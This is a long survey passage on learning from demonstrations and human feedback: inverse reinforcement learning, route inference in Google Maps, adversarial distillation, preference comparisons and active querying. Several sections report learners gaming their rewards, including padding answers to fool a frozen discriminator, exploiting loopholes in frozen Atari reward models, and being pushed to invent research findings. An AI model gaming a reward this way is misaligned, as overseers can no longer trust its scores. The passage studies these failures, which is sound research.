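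Other researchers give the learner the expert's experience without moving the learner. Reinforcement learners often store past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from them repeatedly. In *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024), Wu and Choudhury put the expert's steps in this buffer and also used the expert's actions to estimate long-term values. On four simulated bodies, the learner reached 70% of the expert's performance 2.1 to 18 times as fast as with a maximum entropy method. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found that expert data in the buffer sped up learning on all four of its simulated tasks.

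Starting from the expert's states requires a simulator that can be set to any state, because you can't, for example, put a real car in the middle of traffic at 25 metres per second to practise the next decision.

### How copying goes wrong

Inferring a reward is worth the effort only if it works better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning. The usual argument against cloning is that its errors compound. A cloned driver that drifts slightly from the expert's path reaches a state missing from the recordings, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further away.

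Suppose a cloned driver has a 0.1% chance of a first mistake on each step, and after a mistake it gets every remaining step wrong. Over 100 steps, which is ten seconds on Abbeel and Ng's highway, it loses an average of about 5 steps. Over 200 steps it loses about 19. For small error rates, the loss is roughly

εT²/2

where ε is the chance of a mistake per step and T is the number of steps. If the driver recovered at once, the loss would be only εT, or 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

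Ross and Bagnell established the quadratic worst case in 2010. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) contrasts it with DAgger, a later method in which the learner acts and the expert says what to do in the states the learner reaches. DAgger's worst-case loss grows only in proportion to T, but the expert has to stay available. Inverse methods also let the learner act, but they use the inferred reward in place of the expert to judge unfamiliar states.

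Cloning also treats all departures from the expert as equally bad. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, a learner moves along three rows and earns 1 for each step in the top two. The expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step slips down a row 10% of the time, and its later policy always goes straight. If the learner copies the expert on the first step, a slip loses it the reward for the remaining 99 steps of a 100-step task, so it loses 9.9 on average. If it moves up first, a slip only takes it back to the middle. A learner that can try out its own future actions discovers that moving up is better, but a cloner never will because the expert never moved up.

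However, T² is a worst case. It assumes that mistakes are hard to undo and that the demonstrations are no help once the learner has made one. When Swamy and colleagues gave learners 25 demonstrations of simulated robot tasks, cloning already matched the expert. To make the comparison informative, they had to replace some of the learners' actions with random ones, which pushed the learners into states the expert had not visited.

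The paper's method, FILTER, starts some practice runs from the expert's states and the others from the usual starting point. It needs this mixture because a learner that practises only from the expert's states can also suffer the quadratic loss. FILTER did better than both cloning and a strong version of GAIL in four of five environments. Two of the five were mazes with no added randomness, so cloning can fail even without added noise. But copying may be enough when there are plenty of demonstrations and few surprises.

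### Two hundred million road segments

The largest test of an inferred reward on a real task is *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), in which Barnes and colleagues inferred travellers' route preferences using 110 million training trips and a road network with 200 million states. By comparison, Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study covered a single city.

Route planning suits inverse reinforcement learning because every trip can have a different destination. A policy would need separate turn probabilities for each destination, so its size would grow with the square of the number of road segments. A reward needs only one number for each possible move, whatever the destination. Google can compute these numbers in advance and find the best route with an ordinary fast search.

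To reduce computation, the researchers divided the world into regions with separate reward models, and merged segments where a driver has no choice of turn, which contributed to a 2.7-fold increase in training speed. They also combined two older methods. Maximum entropy considers every route to the destination, which is slow. A margin-based method from 2006 considers only the best route, which is fast but works poorly when drivers are imperfect. The new algorithm, *receding horizon inverse planning* (RHIP), considers all routes for the next H segments and assumes the driver takes the best route after that. With H = 10, it was slightly more accurate than maximum entropy and trained 70% faster. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, weighing the nearby alternatives and estimating the rest.

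They counted a route as correct only if it matched the driver's exactly:

| Route planner | Nine test cities | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 42.8% |
| RHIP, reward as a weighted sum of features | 45.5% | |
| RHIP, full reward model | 50.3% | 49.6% |

Worldwide, the inferred reward was right about 16% more often than the hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in the nine cities, the gain was about 24%. Training the worldwide model took 1.4 years of graphics processor time, spread over many machines.

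Most of the improvement in the nine cities came from a more flexible reward, which added 4.8 percentage points to the 2.8 gained with the weighted sum. The full model combines a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment and has about 360 million parameters. With this model, RHIP's lead over maximum entropy was only 0.2 points. Barnes and colleagues call this lead statistically significant, but their threshold was p < 0.122, much looser than the usual 0.05.

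Some of these adjustments have little to do with what travellers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used it anyway, so the model gave that segment a large positive reward. This produces good routes, but anyone reading the reward as a list of preferences would wrongly conclude that drivers especially like that road.

The trips came from people using the navigation feature, so some of them were probably following the old system's advice. If so, the test favours the old system, and the true gain may be larger. The study is strong evidence that an inferred reward can beat a hand-tuned one at this scale, but it doesn't show whether inference beats copying, because it did not include a cloned policy.

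### Language models as imitators

Experiments with language models have directly compared inferring a reward with copying. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as an MDP without a reward, in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The transitions are therefore known exactly, and only the reward is missing.

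*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to give a high probability to each token of an expert's answer, given the text before it. This is behavioural cloning, and it has cloning's weakness, because the model learns from the expert's text but must continue its own text when somebody uses it.

Cloning and adversarial training also fail differently when a model cannot reproduce everything the expert does. Cloning penalizes the model for giving a low probability to anything the expert wrote, so the model learns to cover every kind of answer. A discriminator penalizes the model for writing things the expert would not, so the model can concentrate on the kinds it does well. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a teacher whose outputs formed several clusters and a student that could produce only one. The cloned student spread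 its probability over all the possible outputs, including ones the teacher rarely produced, while the adversarially trained student settled on a region it could reach.

### Learning from answers alone

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a single model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons and then answers a question. As the critic, it compares the policy's answer with an expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller reward for a tie.

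In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) use a separate judge that evaluates one answer at a time, without access to the model's reasoning. The judge estimates the probability D that the answer came from the expert. The model's reward is D, whereas GAIL would use −log(1 − D).

Both groups tested their methods on problems with checkable answers, but hid the checker from the learner. For comparison, they also trained models with the checker as the reward. These are the percentages of correct answers on new problems:

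| Task | Fine-tuning on expert answers | Reward learned from expert answers | Reward from a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, combining four numbers to make 24 (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| General mathematics, largest model (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers (Bou and colleagues) | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown as a programming task (Bou and colleagues) | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
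| Chemical formula from a text description of a molecule's structure (Bou and colleagues) | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

Models trained with the learned reward did better than fine-tuned models in four of the five comparisons, mostly by a wide margin. But the expert answers showed no working, so the fine-tuned models learned to give the product of two four-digit numbers immediately, which is very hard. The other models could work it out first and were rewarded only for the result. Reasoning before answering probably explains much of the gap. Fine-tuning did clearly better on the chemistry task, where Bou and colleagues suspect that such reasoning matters less.

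Bou and colleagues found that the learned reward beat the checker by 1 to 14 percentage points in their three tasks, but they trained with the learned reward for longer, which may explain some of the lead. A learned reward could still plausibly help. A checker gives every wrong answer zero, so a model that gets every attempt wrong learns nothing from them. A learned reward can score a near miss above a wild guess, and in these experiments its scores did tend to be higher for answers closer to the right one.

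A judge can train a model to multiply without being told which answers are right. At first it can look for differences in style, but a product is only a number, so once the model's answers have the right form, the main difference left is that some are wrong. The judge has to be capable enough to detect this. In the programming version of Countdown, the model reached 71.8% with a small judge and 87.8% with one almost 20 times as large.

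In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix faulty programs, using fixes written by people. The discriminator learned that people make small edits, and the model copied this habit, but its accuracy did not improve because whether a fix works is much harder to detect than how long it is. With a reward based only on automatic tests, the model passed more tests by rewriting whole programs. Multiplying the two rewards, so that the tests covered correctness and the demonstrations covered style, raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

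### When the expert's reasoning is available

Copying is more likely to do well when the demonstrations include the reasoning. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared fine-tuning on expert reasoning with an adapted form of AIRL, using three models and three sets of questions. They tried giving the learned reward at every token, at every 15th token, and only at the end of the answer. With the best of these options chosen for each pairing of model and question set, the learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine pairings.

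Choosing the best version after seeing the results could exaggerate the success, but the version with one reward at the end also won seven of the nine comparisons by itself. Its advantage over fine-tuning was large only on school arithmetic problems, at 14 to 16 percentage points. On the medical and general science questions, it ranged from 3.9 points worse to 1.7 points better, and most of these differences are within the margins of error.

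The method also used information that copying doesn't. The researchers added the model's reasoning to the good examples when its final answer matched the expert's, and to the bad examples when it didn't. Because the expert's answer is normally right, this is close to checking whether the model's answer is correct.

The learned reward can also be used to choose among a model's answers, which a cloned policy cannot offer. Fanconi and colleagues had a trained model answer each question 16 times and used the reward to pick one answer. This beat a random pick in 26 of 27 cases. The reward could also help find errors. When the researchers changed a number or an operation in a correct solution, the reward often dropped most sharply within a few tokens of the change.

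### Writing that resembles the expert's

Rewards learned from demonstrations should be most useful on tasks where no checker exists. Cai and colleagues trained models to write poems and used another language model, GPT-5, to compare those poems with experts' poems. GPT-5 chose the poem by the model trained with a learned reward 25.0% of the time, and the fine-tuned model's poem 5.9% of the time.

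Bou and colleagues trained a model to write summaries of medical research proposals from their titles. Biomedical researchers shown one real and one generated summary mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Before this training, the same model fooled researchers 44% of the time, but each figure comes from about 100 comparisons, so the improvement could be partly chance. Five language models given the same task were fooled 35% of the time by the trained model, but only 4% of the time by a fine-tuned model.

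Fooling a reader is a doubtful measure of quality here. The model sees only a title, so it invents any preliminary findings in its summary. Real summaries report such findings, so rewarding the model for writing similar summaries encourages it to make findings up.

The gains over copying can also be small. Ye and colleagues trained five models on the answers of a stronger one, GPT-5-Chat, and used another model to score the results on everyday requests. Their adversarial method beat fine-tuning every time, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points, with all the scores between 47 and 53. The lead was usually a little larger on other sets of requests, where fine-tuning had often brought little or no improvement.

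### When the learner exploits the reward

A reward inferred from examples is reliable only near those examples, and maximizing it tends to push a policy away from them. Suppose an expert's answers are about 400 words long and the learner's are about 250. A discriminator may learn to score longer answers as more expert-like, which is correct in that range. If the reward is then frozen, the learner can keep adding words until its answers reach 1,000, a length at which the discriminator had no training examples from the expert or the learner.

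Ye and colleagues measured this problem. They fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers, trained a discriminator to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and froze the discriminator. Then they trained the student to maximize the discriminator's score. After about 300 training steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536 and quite unlike the teacher's.

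The frozen discriminator had been trained only on how the teacher's answers differed from the student's at one moment. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows mathematically that a discriminator's reward depends on which student answers it was trained against. When Ye and colleagues kept training the discriminator alongside the student, it soon came to identify overlong answers as the student's and stopped rewarding them. Training then stayed stable for thousands of steps. The researchers still took answer length into account when they chose which version of each model to report.

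Rewards that are not inferred from demonstrations can fail in the same way. In one of Bou and colleagues' experiments, the judge was a fixed language model that compared generated research summaries with real ones and was told that the real ones were biomedical. The learner's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 summaries were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the judge was trained alongside the learner, the summaries covered a wide range of biomedical topics.

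A critic that keeps training can stop recognising a trick that the learner no longer uses, and the learner can then return to it. Cai and colleagues therefore also train the critic on old answers. Without these answers, the smallest model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning. The learned reward can also rise while accuracy stays flat. Fanconi and colleagues saw this mostly when they rewarded every token. In the worst case, a model trained this way answered 38.4% of arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning.

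Continuous training also gives up some of the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning. Google can store its inferred reward, inspect it and use it for any destination, but a judge that has adapted to one learner may guide another poorly. Bou and colleagues note that the judge can be discarded after training.

### Where each method is in use

Google Maps is the clearest case of an inferred reward in everyday use, since Barnes and colleagues built their reward to serve live route requests. Language model developers also rely heavily on learned rewards, but they usually infer them from preference comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar call this a core technique for chatbots, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one. Inferring rewards from demonstrations is newer for language models, and the evidence for it comes mainly from research experiments on fairly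 small models.

Copying remains the normal way to learn from demonstrations. A language model's initial training on large amounts of text is a form of copying, and fine-tuning on expert answers usually follows. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the dominant way to train one model on another's text, because it is simple and stable. Adversarial methods often begin with fine-tuning too. When Ye and colleagues left out the student's fine-tuning, one model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, and it lost most of its lead over plain copying.

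Some robots learn from demonstrations without simply copying them or inferring a reward. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded one demonstration of each of six tasks, such as inserting a plug or hanging up a spoon. The reward came from a person, who labelled each attempt a success or a failure. While the robot practised, the program steered it back whenever it strayed too far from the recorded path, until the robot could manage alone. After eight minutes of training, it inserted a plug in 50 out of 50 attempts. An earlier method that started with 20 demonstrations but had no such steering failed all 50. The new method also beat cloning on all six tasks.

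## When is human input worth its cost?

Human input is worth buying if it improves the learner's behaviour enough to repay the person's time. An answer that would leave the behaviour unchanged is worth nothing, however cheap it is. *Active reinforcement learning*, which Krueger and colleagues and Schulze and Evans study, makes this trade-off part of the task. The learner receives a reward on every step but sees it only if it pays a fixed price, c. Its return is

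Σ (rₜ − c × iₜ)

where iₜ is 1 if the learner pays to look on step t and 0 if it doesn't. Rewards that the learner never sees still count. In a clinical trial, for example, a drug helps or harms a patient whether or not a doctor measures the effect.

### What one look is worth

Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5 on every step. Option B gives either 1 on every step or 0 on every step, with equal chance, and the learner isn't told which. Without more information, both options have an expected reward of 0.5 per step.

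If it tries B once and pays to look, the first step still brings 0.5 on average. Half the time the learner sees a 1, stays with B and earns 1 on each remaining step. Otherwise it switches to A and earns 0.5. That averages 0.75 a step, so over T steps the look gains

(0.75 − 0.5) × (T − 1) = 0.25(T − 1)

With 21 steps left, a look is worth 5, so the learner should look if the cost is below 5. With two steps left, a look is worth only 0.25. Waiting doesn't help, because after ten of the 21 steps without a look, the learner knows no more than it did at the start and a look is worth only 2.5. Krueger and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that, when the options never change, the best plan is to look at every step up to some point and then stop for good.

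One look is enough here because B always gives the same reward. Suppose instead that B gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.2, both equally likely, and otherwise gives nothing. B's expected reward is 0.4, so the learner prefers A. One success would raise B's expected reward to 0.5, which equals A's, so a single look gives the learner no reason to switch. Two successes in a row, which happen one time in five, would raise it to 0.56. With 1,000 steps left, the average gain is 0.2 × 0.06 × 1,000 = 12, while trying B the first time gives up only 0.1 in expected reward. A learner that values looks one at a time would miss this gain and stop too early.

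### Why long tasks make the decision hard

The usual exploration rules fail when observing a reward has a cost c. Some give untested actions a bonus and then plan as if the inflated rewards were real. Thompson sampling draws one plausible reward function at random and plans as if it were true. A learner that already knows the rewards has no reason to observe them at a cost, so a learner following either kind of rule never does. Q-learning also fails, because taking an action and observing its reward always scores c less than taking the same action without observing.

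The learner also has to work out which rewards affect its choices. If every route begins with the same corridor, the reward for walking down it cannot affect the choice of route, so only the rewards after the first fork are worth finding out.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impossible because, for K options that either succeed or fail, the number of possible records after n steps grows roughly as n²ᴷ. With 100 steps, that is about 100 million records for two options and a trillion for three. Learning also leads to more regret than in an ordinary bandit problem, where a learner loses very little by trying two nearly equal options to find the better one. Here every observation costs c, however close the options are. Krueger and colleagues note that the worst-case regret over T rounds therefore grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million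 rounds.

Schulze and Evans tried to estimate the value of asking to see a reward by simulating possible futures. This is difficult because the learner loses some reward as soon as it asks, and makes up the loss only if it uses the answer well on many later steps. If the simulated learner acts partly at random, it wastes the answer, and asking seems not to be worthwhile. In their program, BAMCP++, the simulated learner therefore learns from the answers it receives.

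One test problem had two options, which succeeded 20% and 80% of the time, and each look at a reward took 0.5 off the learner's score. With more than 15 steps, BAMCP++ did almost as well as a learner that always chose the better option and looked three times. An earlier version without the improved simulations rarely looked and did little better than chance.

On 25 random tasks with five states each, BAMCP++ averaged 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a simple rule that looks at each action's reward the first N times. BAMCP++ also scored higher on four tasks with a fork when they lasted 30 episodes, but the simple rule scored higher on all four when they lasted 50. On the longest of these, with 250 steps, the rule scored 42.9 and BAMCP++ scored 32.9, because the same 200,000 simulations had to cover a much longer future. The simple rule might do worse if some rewards were far noisier than others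 and had to be observed more often.

Krueger and colleagues' rules also had mixed results. In one task with a high query cost, a learner that never asked for feedback did remarkably well. Both groups let the learner ask only about the action it has just taken. Krueger and colleagues suggest letting it ask about earlier actions too.

### Asking about recordings

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people about recordings of the learner. Three processes run side by side:

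1. The learner acts, and adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long, and asks a person which is better.
3. A reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the answers so far.

The person can also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. The model uses predicted rewards to calculate the probability that the person will choose each clip. The formula is the one T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations, but with an added 10% chance that the person answers at random, so even a clearly better clip has only a 95% predicted chance of being chosen.

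Having people judge recorded clips removes the timing problem that TAMER's credit rule is meant to solve. The program tracks which steps each clip contains, so the answer applies to those steps however long the person takes. People took three to five seconds on average, which would span 20 to 33 steps in Mountain Car, where a step lasts about 150 milliseconds. The learner can also keep practising while it waits.

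A comparison between two clips doesn't show which moment mattered, so the model must infer this from many pairs. A short clip also can't show consequences that come later. In the game Q\*bert, learners trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

Christiano and colleagues found that 700 human comparisons per task were enough for simulated robots to nearly match learners that received the true reward. For Atari games, they used 5,500 comparisons per game, with mixed results. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task and judged less than 1% of the learner's behaviour. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to describe with a formula, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

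For one game, five hours of human comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computation cost about $25. Paying someone the same wage to watch a learner for 1,000 hours would cost about $7,200. Recording the learner's behavior and asking about only a sample of it therefore saves far more than any further reduction in questions could, since halving the number of comparisons would save only $18 a game.

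The person cannot make all the comparisons between clips at the start of training, though. When Christiano and colleagues tried this with Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the same rally going endlessly. The early clips had not shown this behaviour, so nobody could have objected to it.

### Comparisons in language model training

Comparisons suit language models even better than games. Two clips from a game usually start in different situations, so one may look better only because the learner was luckier before the clip began. Two answers to the same question start from the same point, and both are complete when the person reads them.

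Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, describe the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, then collect comparisons, train a reward model on them, and use reinforcement learning to increase the predicted reward. A newer method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It defines the reward of answer y to prompt x as

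r(x, y) = β[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the same model before this stage, and β is a positive constant. An answer has a positive reward if the model has become more likely to write it. Training on comparisons raises the reward of the preferred answer relative to the other one.

Learning from human comparisons can require many labels. Ji and colleagues used about 62,000 comparisons, and reading two full answers takes much longer than watching two short clips. At one minute each, the comparisons would take more than 1,000 hours.

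### Choosing which questions to ask

Asking for human labels only when the reward model is unsure has not reliably saved labels. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and chose the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no benefit from the same idea and went back to random choice. Disagreement between models shows that the reward is uncertain, but resolving that uncertainty may not change what the learner does. For example, if every route passes through the same corridor, learning the corridor's reward doesn't help the learner choose a route.

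Ji and colleagues' method, ADPO, compares the predicted rewards of the two answers. If they differ by less than a threshold, a person labels which answer is better. Otherwise, ADPO uses the model's own prediction as the label. (The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but its description and results fit this version.) With a threshold of 1.5, a person labels every pair for which the model's confidence in its prediction is below 82%.

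| Training | Labels requested | Average over six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before comparisons | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all comparisons | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO used about half as many labels as ordinary DPO and had a slightly higher average score. But its lead comes from one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five tests, it averaged 0.31 points lower than DPO. Stopping DPO early also used over 40% fewer labels and lowered the average by only 0.06 points. Many of the labels were evidently unnecessary, but these results are only weak evidence that ADPO is good at finding the useful ones.

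*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) found a similar result in robotics. A simulated robot arm could ask for help when its performance got worse or stopped improving, but it had to wait between requests and had a limited total budget. It learned to pick up a cube every time, with half as many requests as an arm that always asked. Without help, the success rate was 61%.

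Asking at random also led to 100% success, with slightly fewer requests. Muraleedharan and J H attribute this to the task being simple: the arm only needs the cube's position, and help is useful at almost any moment. Always asking had the highest return even after subtracting the penalty they assumed for each request. The study reports no human participants, so it doesn't test whether well-timed requests would tire people less.

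### Letting a model do the judging

ADPO also tests replacing some of the outside labels with the model's own. At a threshold of 1.5, the model supplied almost half of the labels. When Ji and colleagues discarded the cases where the model was confident instead of letting it label them, the average fell to about 58.5, so the model's own labels were useful.

Relying more heavily on the model's own labels made it worse at arithmetic. At a threshold of 1.0, the model labelled about three quarters of the pairs itself, and its score on school arithmetic problems fell to 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for ordinary DPO and 27.9% before any training on comparisons. Its TruthfulQA score rose over the same range of thresholds. The loss from replacing outside judgements therefore depends heavily on the skill, and an average score can hide it.

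The outside labels that Ji and colleagues call human came from GPT-4, a language model, and were part of the data used to train the chatbot Zephyr. The experiment therefore compares two AI judges and cannot show what is lost by replacing people.

AI judges already do much of this work in research, as in the experiments with shopping advice and poems, but they don't always agree with people. Bou and colleagues' generated research summaries fooled biomedical researchers more often than they fooled language models, so AI judges aren't always less accurate when they disagree with people.

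### Adding a trainer to a task with a score

A short period of human training can speed up learning even when a task already has its own reward. Knox and Stone describe human reward as rich in information but flawed, and a task's own reward as poor in information but correct by definition. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) tested eight ways of using both in Mountain Car. Knox and Stone gave a Sarsa(λ) learner the reward models from two earlier TAMER trainers, one typical and one the best of 19.

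The best method used the trainer's model only to choose actions. The learner picked the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w × Ĥ(s, a)

and multiplied w by 0.98 after each episode. After 100 episodes, the trainer's influence was down to 13% of its initial strength. The learner still updated Q from the task's reward alone, so a trainer's mistakes could delay it but could not permanently change its goal. With both trainers' models, this method beat Sarsa(λ) alone and TAMER alone, in total reward and in final performance. DQN-TAMER later combined its two estimates in much the same way.

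High starting values of Q, which encourage exploration, were best for Sarsa(λ) alone but worked against a trainer's advice. The learner tried the recommended action first, lowered its value, and then preferred actions the trainer would have rejected. Low starting values avoided this problem.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Using predicted human reward to guide the choice of action worked again, but adding it to the task's reward made no significant difference there, even with the best weight they tried.

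The trainer could also join in at any time. The program gave the trainer's model more influence in situations similar to those in which the trainer had recently given feedback, and reduced this influence when training stopped. Sessions took about 8 minutes for Mountain Car and 15 for the pole. Learners with a trainer did better than Sarsa(λ) in every condition, but this evidence is preliminary because there were only three runs of each and one of the researchers was the trainer.

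### Demonstrating first and comparing later

Comparisons are an inefficient way to start training a learner. A choice between two clips conveys at most about one bit of information, and if no clip shows useful behaviour, the person has none to choose. Ibarz and colleagues therefore started with demonstrations. Their learner first copied an expert's play, then produced its own clips for people or a program to compare, and trained on the resulting reward model. It also kept the demonstrations in memory.

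In some experiments, the program created extra comparisons without more human input. It paired each of the learner's early clips with a clip of the expert and marked the expert's as better. It could add another 2k comparisons to the k it had requested.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat imitation alone in at least seven of nine Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, comparisons alone led to no progress. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually one playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement. Most of the comparisons came from a program that knew the true score, so the estimate of time saved is based largely on simulated feedback.

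Human judges did about as well as the program in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They tended to favour clips in which the learner seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which sometimes trapped it in repetitive behaviour. Poor demonstrations also did harm in Enduro, a racing game, where the expert played relatively badly and learners did better without the demonstrations.

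People also had to keep giving feedback during training. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a successful reward model and trained a new learner on it, the learner found loopholes in three games, and its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed. During normal training, people could mark such behaviour as bad once it appeared in the clips.

### One demonstration and no live supervisor

For a physical robot, the expensive part may be the person who stands by to rescue it. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues automated these rescues with AutoSERL, a program that steers the robot back towards a single recorded demonstration. When the robot's hand is more than 2 centimetres from the demonstrated path, the program moves it only to a point further along that path. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program returns it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration.

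They compared AutoSERL with HIL-SERL, in which a person watches and takes control when necessary. HIL-SERL also started with 20 demonstrations per task instead of one. The figures are the minutes of training before the robot succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts:

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 | 6 |
| Insert a plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hang up a hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
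| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Open a drawer | 45 | 45 |

The automatic rescues were at least as effective as human ones in five of the six tasks. The robot also learned to finish the plug task in 54 steps, compared with 99 in the recorded demonstration, so it was not just retracing the recording.

Besides labelling each attempt, people had to mark two recovery points on the demonstration. Liu and colleagues expect the method to struggle when a task can go wrong in many ways, because one recording cannot show how to recover from all of them.

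### How much human effort the studies used

| Study | Human input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, 2004, driving | 2 minutes of driving per style, then inspection of the learned policies | Imitated all five styles |
| TAMER, 2009, Tetris | Key presses, mostly during the first five games | About 66 lines in the third game |
| Knox and Stone, 2012, TAMER with a coded reward | 8 or 15 minutes of key presses | Beat Sarsa(λ) in a few runs |
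| COACH, 2017, robot | Under 2 minutes of button presses per behaviour | Learned all five behaviours |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017, simulated robots | 700 comparisons, or about 35 to 60 minutes | Nearly matched the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017, Atari | 5,500 comparisons, or about 5 hours | Mixed |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018, Atari | A few demonstrated games and up to 6,800 comparisons | Beat imitation in most games |
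| GUIDE, 2024, three games | 10 minutes of continuous rating | Up to 30 points more success in the mazes than without a trainer |
| Ji and colleagues, 2024, language model | 32,000 comparisons, by their count | Slightly higher average than with 62,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026, robot | One demonstration per task and a label for each attempt | 50 out of 50 in all six tasks |

The table doesn't show which method takes the least human effort, because the tasks range from a robot approaching a ball to a chatbot answering questions, and each study stopped at a different level of performance. Some trainers were researchers who knew the algorithm, while others had never seen it. The table also leaves out work done outside the sessions. Abbeel and Ng's two minutes of driving were enough only because somebody had already chosen 15 suitable features and built a simulator. COACH's two minutes don't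 include the time spent designing the robot's inputs.

The person's abilities and the learner's training time are better guides to choosing a form of human input. Live reward makes sense when training takes minutes, the effects of an action are soon visible, and somebody is willing to watch throughout. It becomes impractical when a learner needs thousands of hours of practice. Comparisons then work better because people can judge a small sample of its behavior whenever they have time. They also suit tasks that people can judge but cannot perform, such as a one-legged robot's backflip.

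If a competent person can do the task, it is often best to collect demonstrations first, particularly when a beginner would almost never succeed by chance. A demonstration gives the learner a whole sequence of useful actions. Thousands of comparisons could not supply this in Montezuma's Revenge. Comparisons or outcome labels can then help the learner outperform the demonstrator. But when a drug's effect appears months later, nobody can demonstrate the right prescription or judge it from a short clip, so the money is better spent on measuring outcomes.
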